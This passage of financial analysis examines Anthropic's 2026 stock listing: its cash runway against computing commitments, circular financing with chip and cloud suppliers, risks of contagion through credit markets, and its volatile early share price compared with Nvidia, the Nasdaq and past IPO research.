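A rough calculation shows how long the money would last. After the share sales Anthropic had about $248 billion, based on Mowshowitz's figure for its cash before the listing. Costs other than computing used up about 33% of revenue in the second quarter and 27% in the third, leaving out pay in shares and other items that don't use cash. At 30%, each year's change is:

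Change in cash = 70% of revenue − computing payments

The payments below are assumptions that fit the published totals and rise each year. In the growth case, revenue reaches Goldman Sachs' forecast of $136 billion in 2027 and then grows 35% a year, and Anthropic buys extra computing whenever its contract payments are less than half of revenue. In the other case, revenue stays at October's run rate of $81 billion.

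| Year | Payments under existing contracts | Revenue, growth case | Cash at year end, growth case | Cash at year end, no growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | $75 billion | $136 billion | $268 billion | $230 billion |
| 2028 | $100 billion | $184 billion | $297 billion | $186 billion |
| 2029 | $125 billion | $248 billion | $345 billion | $118 billion |
| 2030 | $136 billion | $335 billion | $412 billion | $39 billion |

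If Anthropic grows, it never runs short of cash. If it doesn't grow and its payments stay at their 2030 level, it would run out around the middle of 2031. Without growth or the money from the share sales, it would have run out at about the end of 2029, so the listing delayed the shortfall by roughly eighteen months. If the starting balance were $20 billion lower, the 2031 date would come three months earlier.

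Other assumptions change the result more. Cash would run out in the spring of 2030 if Anthropic also had to pay the extra $150 billion to $175 billion between 2028 and 2031, and at about the same time if revenue fell by a third and costs other than computing stayed the same. If half of the conditional $213.8 billion fell due before 2031 and Anthropic did not have to pay that half, the money would last into 2032. The calculation leaves out tax, the interest Anthropic earns on its cash, and what it may spend on building its own data centres.

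Anthropic needs revenue of about $107 billion in 2027 and $194 billion in 2030 to cover the assumed payments without drawing on its cash. Sales in New Constructs' low scenario fall short of that every year, but Anthropic would still have about $190 billion in cash at the end of 2030. The commitments are therefore a poor reason to expect Anthropic to fail in the next two or three years, though a company with flat sales and shrinking cash would get into trouble well before it ran out of cash. Suppliers would ask for payment in advance, and Anthropic would have to sell new shares at a low price.

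At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described how the company decides how much computing capacity to order. It risks losing customers to competitors if it orders too little and being unable to cover its bills if it orders too much. He said Anthropic plans around growth near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible, which means it sees about a one in ten chance that growth will be worse than the plan allows for. Amodei said this before Anthropic signed the SpaceX contracts and some others. Anthropic may also misjudge how bad an outcome could be, because it has only experienced rapid growth.

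### One dollar from Nvidia and back

Most of the companies Anthropic has to pay also own part of it. Critics call this circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products.

Suppose Nvidia pays Anthropic $1 for a share. Anthropic pays the dollar to SpaceX for computing on Nvidia chips. SpaceX spends 40 cents on buildings and electricity and 60 cents on more Nvidia chips, which cost Nvidia 20 cents to make. Nvidia reports 60 cents of sales and 40 cents of profit, and it still owns the share. The proportions are invented, but money does move this way.

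Nobody in the example has acted dishonestly. Nvidia has in effect paid 60 cents for a share priced at $1, which amounts to a discount on its chips. But its accounts may lead investors to overvalue the company. If they value Nvidia at 25 times its yearly profit, the extra 40 cents of profit adds $10 to its market value. That makes sense only if the sale recurs every year, and in this example Nvidia would have to invest another dollar each time.

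Nvidia bought $10 billion of shares in the private placement, for 0.91% of Anthropic. *Nvidia may put $10bn into Anthropic's IPO* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported in September that it was considering the investment. But Nvidia had disclosed an agreement to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic a year earlier, and Cape Fear Advisors thinks this purchase fulfilled it. If so, Nvidia and AMD had already promised $12.5 billion, nearly half of the $26 billion placement, and were not making a new judgement about the offer price. Google bought its $10 billion of shares by exercising an option, so it could have declined.

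The loop is more direct for Alphabet's Google, because Google itself sells computing to Anthropic. It bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March and another $10 billion in the placement. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average about $16.5 billion a year. At that rate, Google's $10 billion from the placement would return to it in a little over seven months.

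Amazon ties its money to computing most explicitly, having offered up to $15 billion more in steps of $5 billion as the two companies reach milestones for computing capacity. It also holds $6.2 billion of older loans that convert into 1.84 billion shares, at about $3.37 each. A 12% ownership cap delays most of that conversion, and the shares not yet issued account for much of the gap between Anthropic's two share counts. At the closing price on 3 December, Amazon's shares and unconverted loans were worth about $422 billion, nearly four times the minimum Anthropic must pay Amazon for computing.

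The circular financing is small compared with Anthropic's computing commitments. Google's $20 billion, the other $16 billion of the placement, and the $13 billion that Amazon has invested since 2023 come to $49 billion. Further conditional financing from Google and Amazon would bring the total to $74 billion. Excluding Google's earlier investments, that is 8% of the $900.9 billion in commitments. Customers or other investors have to supply the rest.

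### The comparison with Lucent

Critics compare these arrangements with the loans that telephone equipment makers gave their customers in the late 1990s. In 1998 Lucent, one of the largest American equipment makers, agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young telephone company that used much of the money to buy equipment from Lucent. Lucent's sales rose, and investors rewarded it for the growth. When Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, Lucent lost a customer and also lost money on the loans.

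Anthropic's defenders reply that customers outside the loop now provide most of its revenue. About 80% of revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use. Some does come from inside the loop, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft buy Claude for their own use. But the five largest customers supplied only 21% of revenue in the third quarter, so even if all five were investors in Anthropic, 79% came from other customers. Anthropic's operations also brought in more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, so it didn't need Nvidia's investment to cover its operating costs in that period.

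This is a good reply to the charge that Anthropic's revenue is artificial. It is a weaker defence of the suppliers, because their investors are counting on future payments from Anthropic that are far larger than what it pays now. Most of the money suppliers put into Anthropic bought shares. If Anthropic does badly, those shares lose value, but a shareholder cannot demand repayment and so can't push the company into bankruptcy the way an unpaid lender can.

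Broadcom's position is closer to Lucent's. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that in June the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a separate company that would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, agreed to protect the safest part of the debt, apparently about $31 billion, against a fall in the chips' value. It also offers Anthropic financing for the rent. If Anthropic stopped paying and nobody else wanted the chips, Broadcom could lose future sales and have to compensate the lenders for losses on past sales, much as Lucent did.

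### What lenders charge

Damodaran put Anthropic's credit rating at BB+, one step below investment grade, before the company had received the IPO money. The rating matters less to Anthropic, whose only outstanding notes are held by Amazon, than to the companies that build data centres for it. A developer that borrows $10 billion for a data centre plans to repay the loan from Anthropic's rent, so lenders look at Anthropic's rating. If they charge two percentage points more than they would for a building let to Microsoft, the developer pays an extra $200 million a year in interest and will try to recover it by charging Anthropic more rent.

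Borrowing became more expensive for AI companies during the autumn. By early November their bonds had been falling in price for weeks, as Scherer noted, and a lower price for existing bonds means a higher interest rate on new ones. If a bond that pays $6 a year falls from $100 to $92, its buyers earn 6.5%, and they will not lend to a similar company at 6%.

Shares in CoreWeave, which borrows to buy AI chips and rents them out, fell 15.5% on 14 October as investors worried about its ability to keep borrowing. Eleven days later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, claimed in an X post quoted by Cape Fear Advisors that lenders had all but stopped financing companies that earn little outside AI data centres. He predicted that many of the more than 200 smaller chip-rental firms would go out of business or merge. Musk has an interest in saying so, because SpaceX competes with those firms and would keep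 Anthropic as a customer for longer if they failed to deliver. His claim was too strong if he meant all AI lending, but CoreWeave's fall shows that investors shared some of his concern.

On 2 November, Anthropic added a warning to its prospectus that some of its suppliers depend on outside financing, and that if this becomes scarce, capacity may arrive late, cost more or not arrive at all. For example, $34.9 billion of its commitment to Lambda ends if Lambda cannot secure the lease on its site, and Nscale has promised only to use its best efforts to find financing. A credit squeeze would therefore reduce Anthropic's bills. If sales were flat, the lower bills would help it survive, but if sales were growing, it would be short of computing again, as it was in the third quarter.

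### How the losses would spread

How badly a supplier would suffer depends on how much of its business comes from Anthropic. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the yearly value of each commitment with the supplier's revenue.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment per year, compared with the supplier's revenue |
| --- | --- |
| Nscale | about 23 times |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Akamai | 39% |
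| Broadcom | 39% |
| Alphabet | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 1.5% |

Losing Anthropic as a customer would barely reduce the three cloud giants' sales. Amazon would lose far more as an investor than as a supplier. It valued its holding in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September, equal to about a third of Amazon's 2025 revenue, although a fall in that value would not stop Amazon from paying its bills. Nscale is far more exposed because it is building a business many times its present size largely around one customer.

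If Anthropic stopped paying a company like Nscale, that company probably could not repay its lenders. The lenders would take over the chips and try to rent them out, adding to the supply just as demand was falling. Rental prices would drop, so CoreWeave and its competitors would earn less, and the chips that secure their loans would be worth less. Lenders would then refuse new loans or charge more for them. Fewer companies could borrow, so orders for new chips would fall at Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD, and at suppliers such as TSMC and Micron.

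The same chain can start without a default. Suppose cloud companies own 100 chips, replace 20 a year as they wear out, and buy another 50 because demand is growing. If demand stops growing, they buy 20 chips instead of 70. The chip makers lose 71% of their sales even though customers are using as much computing as before. Anthropic could save $37 billion a year by giving notice on its SpaceX contracts, but SpaceX would lose that income. According to a Bloomberg report, Anthropic is the unnamed customer that supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter.

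Whether all this would cause a recession depends on much more than Anthropic, whose computing bill for the coming year is about an eleventh of the estimated $800 billion spent annually on AI infrastructure. If the whole industry cut that spending by a quarter, the reduction would be $200 billion a year, equal to about 0.6% of the American economy. The direct effect on the American economy would be smaller, because some of the construction is in other countries and many of the chips are imported. A cut of that size could slow growth noticeably but would probably not cause a recession by itself. A recession would be more likely if share prices fell far enough for households to spend less, or if lenders with bad AI loans stopped lending to other businesses.

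Gensler was more pessimistic, telling CNN in November that the only question was how severe the recession would be. Official bodies had been more cautious. In October 2025 the Bank of England warned that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the International Monetary Fund's chief economist, said that month that an AI bust was unlikely to cause a wider financial crisis. He reasoned that companies were not paying for the boom with debt, so shareholders would lose money but banks would not fail.

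His reasoning still applies to Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which can pay for much of their building from profits. It applies much less well to the chip-rental companies and the vehicles that lease equipment to Anthropic. Their debt is small relative to the financial system, but private funds hold some of it and disclose little, so it would be hard to tell in advance which pension funds, insurers or banks would bear any losses.

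## What the Nvidia crisis, the Nasdaq slide and the share price show

Investors can sell shares long before any company misses a payment, and by October 2026 they were selling AI shares heavily. Anthropic listed while prices were still falling. Its shares dropped below the offer price on their fourth day of trading and closed at a record on their seventh, so both sides of the bubble debate could cite the early trading as evidence.

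### From the October falls to 4 December

Much of the AI boom runs on Nvidia's chips, and the company's shares had been falling since early October. On the morning of Anthropic's debut, Euronews' *Anthropic's record IPO lands as Nvidia suffers its worst run since 2008* (2026) reported that Nvidia was heading for its seventh weekly loss in a row. CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5% on 14 October, and the Nasdaq Composite, an index of nearly all the shares on the Nasdaq exchange, ended the month lower than it started.

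Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, resigned on 12 November. ABC News' *Nvidia stock tumbles after CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026) cited reports of an affair with an alleged spy. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset, and later apologised for falling short of company standards, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026). Nvidia's shares fell more than 14% when trading opened on the morning he resigned but, according to AiSeek's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026), closed only 4.3% down, at $166.19.

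The following week Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, and forecast about $130 billion for the next quarter, but its shares kept falling. On 19 November chip shares rose by as much as 4.7% before Anthropic's first trade, then fell back as Anthropic's shares slid from their high of $115.10. The Nasdaq closed 2.25% lower. Matt Maley, a strategist at Miller Tabak, thought investors had bought AI shares in expectation of a strong debut and sold them once it came. Ted Mortonson of Baird said the day did not matter, because Anthropic's value depends on how it handles the next three years.

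On 20 November the press reported that SEC enforcement staff were reviewing possible accounting issues at Nvidia. The reports did not specify the issues, and a review is not a finding of wrongdoing. Nvidia fell about 14% that day, an index of chip shares fell 10.7% and the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.28%, according to *英伟达暴泻14%，Anthropic跌8.5%，纳指抹去年内涨幅* (楚楚, 2026). The Nasdaq had lost 10% in a week and all of its gain for the year. Some accounts put its fall on 20 November at 3.7%, but that was the S&P 500's loss at the close. The Nasdaq-100, which many savers' funds track, fell 5.61%.

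Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November. Nvidia's shares jumped 31% and the Nasdaq gained about 6.5%. Chip shares fell by nearly 8% the next day, then recovered. *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (Troise, 2026) called the week Wall Street's best in more than a year. The previous week had been the S&P 500's worst since April 2025.

The Nasdaq dropped another 2.4% on 4 December. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) cited OpenAI's flat revenue and a report that Nvidia would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. Even after that drop, the Nasdaq was three fifths of the way back to its level before the week of Anthropic's listing.

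| Date | Anthropic's close | Change on the day | Nasdaq Composite on the day | Anthropic compared with $83 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November | $97.17 (opened at $111.50) | +17.1% | −2.3% | +17% |
| 20 November | $88.91 | −8.5% | −5.3% | +7% |
| 23 November | $87.64 | −1.4% | +6.5% | +6% |
| 24 November | $81.91 (low of $75.61) | −6.5% | −1.5% | −1% |
| 25 November | about $82.79 | +1.1% | −0.6% | just below |
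| 27 November | $91.88 | +11.0% | +2.3% | +11% |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +15.9% | +1.5% | +28% |
| 1 December | about $110.76 | +4.1% | +1.3% | +33% |
| 2 December | $111.78 | +0.9% | −0.5% | +35% |
| 3 December | about $121.04 | +8.3% | +0.3% | +46% |
| 4 December | about $126 | +4.1% | −2.4% | +52% |

The approximate prices come from percentage changes. For 3 December, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) gave a close of $119.68, but EconoTimes published that figure at 1 p.m. New York time, three hours before trading ended. 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026) reported a rise of 8.3%, which puts the close at about $121.

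The last row is the least certain. Early on 4 December the shares touched $124.17, then fell to $114.44 by 9:47 a.m., according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*. *AI股集体下跌，为啥Anthropic还能逆势涨？* (商业侦探社, 2026) claims that they recovered to close 4.1% higher, at a record, but the article carries a notice that AI wrote it. Its figure of a nearly 54% gain in about a week is consistent with the earlier closes, since it matches a rise from $81.91 to $126.

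### How much of the fall Huang explains

On 20 November Nvidia was worth $2.65 trillion less than at its peak, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达暴跌14%，Anthropic IPO次日险破发，AI交易雪崩，纳指跌超5%* (2026). The shares fell from about $174 before Huang resigned to about $126 at the close on 20 November. With roughly 24 billion shares, that drop accounts for about $1.2 trillion of the loss, so more than half of it came before the resignation.

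The scandal could still have caused some of the earlier loss. *It's a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that revelations about Huang had been coming out for a few weeks by then, so they overlapped with the October decline. But a scandal at Nvidia does not explain why lenders were demanding higher interest from other AI companies at the same time, or why Micron and Arm, which Huang does not run, each fell about 14% on 20 November.

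The jump in Nvidia's share price on the day Huang returned is the best evidence of his importance. Mills (2026), in *Jensen Huang, an architect of the AI boom, resigns as Nvidia CEO*, had called it impossible to overstate how critical he was to Nvidia, the AI build-out and the stock market. The shares rose on Monday to about $165, within 1% of their close on the day he resigned, so his return appeared to reverse their losses since then in one day.

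The two reactions don't match, though. If having Huang in charge makes Nvidia worth 31% more, losing him should have cut the share price by about 24% straight away, but it fell by only 4.3%. The rally on 23 November seems to have included a good deal of buying by people who had sold too much the week before, although investors may instead have taken a week to realise how much they had lost. Nvidia's shares fell 5.9% the next day, and Gene Goldman, the chief investment officer of Cetera Financial Group, said a single news story could not settle investors' questions about AI.

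Nvidia's results support the same conclusion. Chuck Carlson, who runs Horizon Investment Services, said they might be among the best quarterly results any company had ever reported, and that Anthropic's listing had not cleared the air as investors had hoped. Nvidia's shares still fell, which suggests investors were worried about something the results don't cover. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) described the deeper concern as whether AI can produce enough profit and productivity to justify what companies spend on chips and data centres. Nvidia's sales come from that spending, so record sales don't show whether it is justified.

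### Interest rates, politics and forced selling

Higher interest rates reduce the present value of distant profits, and most of Anthropic's expected profits are distant. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had raised its rate in September, and traders thought another rise in December almost certain. On several important days, however, rates and shares moved in a way that contradicts a simple story about rates:

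| Period | Yield on ten-year US government bonds | Shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 November | fell from 5.04% to 4.92% | Nasdaq fell 5.3%, Anthropic fell 8.5% |
| 20 November to 3 December | rose from 4.92% to 5.08% | Nasdaq rose 9.5%, Anthropic rose 36% |
| 4 December | fell from 5.08% to 5.02% | Nasdaq fell 2.4%, Anthropic apparently rose 4.1% |

If interest rates had been moving share prices from day to day, the Nasdaq should have risen when yields fell. On 20 November, the fall in shares probably lowered yields, as frightened investors sold shares and bought government bonds. The rate changes were also too small to matter much. In the simple model based on Damodaran's inputs, raising the cost of capital by 0.16 percentage points lowers Anthropic's value by only 3% or 4%.

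Interest rates are a more convincing explanation for the difficult autumn as a whole. With ten-year government bonds paying 5%, investors had a safe alternative to AI shares that they had lacked for most of the previous two decades. Mohit Kumar, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, said on 24 November that shares would rise further before the end of the year only if the Federal Reserve softened its stance, according to 信報's *美股走勢丨納指挫逾2% 輝達回吐8% Anthropic跌穿78美元*. The S&P 500 rose 2.8% over the next six trading days, even though traders still expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates in December.

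Fear of tougher AI regulation after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections may have added to the fall in early November. Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) attributed part of that month's losses to it. But the elections, the usual political explanation, came too late to cause October's losses. They don't explain the rebound either, since the result didn't change between 20 and 30 November.

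Other political news came closer to the worst day. In mid-November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop companies in third countries from giving others remote access to advanced AI chips, according to 信報's *美股走勢丨輝達季績兼Anthropic上市 道指跌逾200點*. On 20 November President Trump said the government would tax companies that build data centres abroad, but gave no rate or date. Both measures threaten chip sellers and cloud companies more directly than Anthropic, which may even gain from some regulation if it can comply more easily than smaller rivals. One rise in Anthropic's share price coincided with a proposal by Dario Amodei on federal AI policy, though EconoTimes noted that the timing did not show that one caused the other.

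Forced selling explains the speed of the fall better than rates or politics. Many funds buy shares partly with borrowed money. Suppose a fund owns $200 of shares, half paid for with a loan, and its lender caps the loan at half the shares' value. If the shares drop 10%, the fund owns $180 of shares and still owes $100. It has to sell $20 of shares to bring the loan down to $80, half of the remaining $160. Those sales push prices lower, which forces other funds to sell.

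Gold provides some evidence for this. Investors often buy it when they are afraid, but its price fell 4.6% on 20 November. David Meger, a metals trader at High Ridge Futures, said some investors were selling gold to raise cash after their losses on shares. Investors would not need to sell gold just because they had changed their minds about AI profits.

The same process can work in reverse. Andrew Slimmon of Morgan Stanley Investment Management said on 27 November that so many short-term investors had sold technology shares that they might be "forced to chase back in". A fund that has sold its AI shares falls behind its competitors when prices recover, so its managers may buy again without having learned anything new about AI. But forced selling starts only after an initial fall, so it cannot explain why AI shares started falling in October. The most plausible causes are doubts about whether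 the spending would pay off and higher borrowing costs.

### Why Anthropic moved on its own

None of these explanations accounts for much of Anthropic's rebound. Between the close on 19 November and the close on 4 December, the Nasdaq rose 1.3%, while Anthropic rose about 30%. The two moved in the same direction on six of the ten trading days after the debut. The correlation between their daily changes was about 0.4, where 1 means that they always move together and 0 means no connection. That suggests the Nasdaq accounts for about a sixth of the variation in Anthropic's price, although ten days are too few for a reliable estimate.

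The clearest difference came on 23 November, when Anthropic's share price fell by 1.4%. Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) noted that the company had missed the rally in AI shares. One reasonable explanation is that Anthropic rents chips rather than selling them, so Huang's return did little for its profits. Some investors may also have sold Anthropic to buy Nvidia while it was cheap, and Anthropic's staff were free to sell. Still, the episode counts against the idea that Anthropic's shares simply track enthusiasm for AI.

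News about the company explains some of the daily moves. Anthropic's shares fell on 24 November, the day of the Axios report about unreleased models, but chip shares fell further. Several brokers recommended Anthropic's shares in the following days. On 3 December EconoTimes linked the rise to technology companies' call for faster adoption of new encryption, after an internal Claude model found new results in cryptography. Cloudflare, an internet security company, described that work as theoretical, and it is hard to see how it could have added much to Anthropic's future profits.

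OpenAI's flat revenue is a more plausible explanation, at least for 4 December. The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI was nearly 20% below its internal revenue target. Shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, had been up 15% in Tokyo but ended the day down 7%. If OpenAI's customers had been moving to Claude, the news would be bad for OpenAI and its suppliers but good for Anthropic. However, most of Anthropic's rise came before the *Journal*'s report.

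The value of Anthropic's outstanding shares rose by about $590 billion from 24 November to 4 December. The company published no quarterly results in that time. Investors may have learned about sales from other sources, but only remarkable news could make a business worth 54% more in seven trading days.

The price could move so far partly because few shares were available to trade. In such a market, a large buyer has to offer a much higher price to find sellers. The public bought 1.127 billion shares and staff could sell up to 315 million more, so at most 11% of the company could change hands. 商业侦探社 reported that $21.6 billion of Anthropic's shares traded on 4 December. At around $120 each, that is about 180 million shares, or one eighth of those available.

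A small supply of shares makes the price move more in both directions. Nearly the same number of shares was available throughout, so the small supply cannot by itself explain why the price fell until 24 November and then rose. It can still raise the price, because short sellers can find few shares to borrow. Optimists can then set the price even if most investors think it is too high.

In March 2000 the network equipment maker 3Com sold about 5% of its subsidiary Palm, which made handheld computers, and kept nearly all the rest. At the end of Palm's first day of trading, 3Com's stake in Palm was worth more than the whole of 3Com. Investors were in effect valuing 3Com's other businesses at about minus $22 billion, although those businesses were profitable and 3Com had plenty of cash. In a 2003 study, Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler found that traders could not correct the error because Palm's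 shares were difficult and expensive to borrow. Anthropic's share price contains no such clear contradiction, so the scarcity of its shares is only a possible reason to think the price is too high.

Demand from index funds made the shortage worse. MSCI, which compiles indexes that funds around the world follow, was due to add Anthropic at the close on 30 November, and the shares rose 15.9% that day, their largest gain. If the funds' purchases had been the only cause, the price should have slipped afterwards, but it rose another 4% on 1 December. The lock-up release on 15 December will be a better test of whether scarcity has been holding the price up. If it has, the release of up to 303 million more shares should lower the price even without bad news about the business.

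Anthropic's price moved by about 6% on an average day in those two weeks. With daily moves that large, a gain or loss of around a quarter over ten trading days is ordinary, even if each day's change is random. Most explanations for particular days may therefore be reasons people gave for random changes.

### SpaceX and the record of earlier listings

SpaceX's listing shows how little the first weeks of trading may reveal. Its offering in June raised $85.7 billion, including the extra shares that its banks sold, and the price rose 19.2% on the first day, slightly more than Anthropic's. On 5 August the shares fell nearly 13% soon after the market opened, reducing the company's value by $210 billion, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻. By those figures, SpaceX was worth about $1.6 trillion before the fall, compared with $1.77 trillion at its offering, although the two values may be based on different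 share counts.

By late November SpaceX's shares were below their offer price. They lost another 5.7% on 24 November, when Anthropic's also fell. On 1 December they slipped by 0.3% while Anthropic's gained 4%, according to 第一财经's *龙头科技股涨跌互现，Anthropic收涨4.05%* (2026). SpaceX's shares started well but did poorly in the autumn, while Anthropic's fell below their offer price almost at once and then recovered. A judgement of SpaceX based on its first eleven trading days would have missed what happened to its shares in August.

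Jay Ritter's 1991 study has a larger, more useful sample of 1,526 American companies that went public between 1975 and 1984. In the three years after their first day of trading, their shares returned an average of 34%, compared with 62% for similar companies that were already listed. In 1995, Ritter and Tim Loughran extended the work to companies that listed between 1970 and 1990. Investors in these companies earned about 5% a year over five years, while investors in companies of the same size that had not issued shares earned about 12%.

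According to Ritter's updated statistics, American IPOs since 1980 have trailed the wider market by roughly 20 percentage points over three years, measured from the first day's closing price. Most of the gap comes from companies that had less than about $100 million of yearly sales when they listed. Those with more sales lagged the market by only a few points.

Anthropic had $35.3 billion of sales in the twelve months before its listing, which puts it among the companies that did almost as well as the market. But companies with large sales usually list at a modest multiple of sales. At its first closing price, Anthropic's fully diluted value was about 50 times its past year's sales, a multiple more typical of small, unproven companies. Very few earlier companies combined such large sales with such a high multiple, so an average over thousands of ordinary listings is a rough guide at best.

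Results also vary widely between companies. An analysis of Ritter's data by the bank UBS found that about 60% of the companies that listed between 1975 and 2011 had lost money for their shareholders after five years. A few enormous successes raise the average. Anthropic could easily be one of them, and its growth makes that more likely than for a typical company, but investors have to pay for that chance in advance.

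First-day gains are a poor predictor of later returns. In Ritter's 1991 study, companies with the biggest first-day gains had a mild tendency to have the worst returns over three years, mostly among small offerings. A 1999 study by Laurie Krigman, Wayne Shaw and Kent Womack covered only the first year. Companies whose shares rose on the first day tended to keep doing better than those whose shares fell, but the worst returns followed first-day gains of more than 60%. Anthropic's 17% gain is slightly encouraging on the 1999 results, while Ritter's findings barely apply to it. Both effects are small compared with the daily movements in Anthropic's share price, which can reach 16%.

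### Why $83 is not a dividing line

Anthropic and its banks chose the offer price to sell about a billion shares in a week when AI shares were falling. It matters a great deal to the people who paid it, but it was not an estimate of Anthropic's value, so later prices cannot prove it right or wrong. On 24 November, when headlines announced that the shares had fallen below the offer price, they traded at almost exactly Damodaran's valuation of about $82 a share, fully diluted. Anyone who accepted that valuation should have considered the shares fairly priced that day.

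The closing prices of $81.91 and $126 are only seven trading days apart. Unless news in between changed the company's value by hundreds of billions of dollars, they can't both have been accurate. In 1986 the economist Fischer Black suggested calling a market efficient if prices are usually between half and twice the true value, because noise makes greater accuracy unrealistic. By that standard, both prices were acceptable if a share was worth between $63 and $164. Damodaran's value falls inside that range. New Constructs' lowest value, about $8 a share using the same share count, is far outside it, and so is the value a very optimistic forecast would support. The price swing doesn't help show which of these valuations is right.

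A market can also slide and recover in the middle of a bubble. The Nasdaq Composite lost about 30% from July to October 1998, and many people concluded that the internet boom was over. The index then more than tripled by March 2000, which seemed to prove them wrong, but the recovery did not show that prices were sound. By October 2002 the index had fallen 78% from its March 2000 level.

A company's shares can cross their offer price several times. The Chinese online retailer Alibaba sold shares at $68 in New York in 2014, in what was then the world's largest IPO. They rose 38% on the first day, fell below $68 within a year, passed $300 in 2020 and were under $68 again in October 2022. Sceptics and supporters could each have claimed twice in those eight years that the share price proved them right, while Alibaba's business grew much larger.

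Anthropic's early trading is more informative about buying that feeds on itself. The share price rose seven times in a row with no new accounts, shares were in short supply, and funds hurried to buy back what they had sold. Buying that feeds on itself would produce this pattern, but so would investors correcting their mistake after overselling a good company in a panic. Surveys of why people bought, or figures for how much they borrowed to do so, would distinguish between the two explanations much better than the price does.

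Chip orders are a better measure of the investment boom than share prices, which reflect it only indirectly. In the week when Nvidia's shares lost 23%, the company forecast that its quarterly sales would rise by another 12%, to about $130 billion. Spending on AI was still growing while the shares fell. Cancelled or postponed orders from Nvidia's customers would be much stronger evidence of a collapsing boom than a fall in share prices, even if Anthropic's shares reached a record on the same day.
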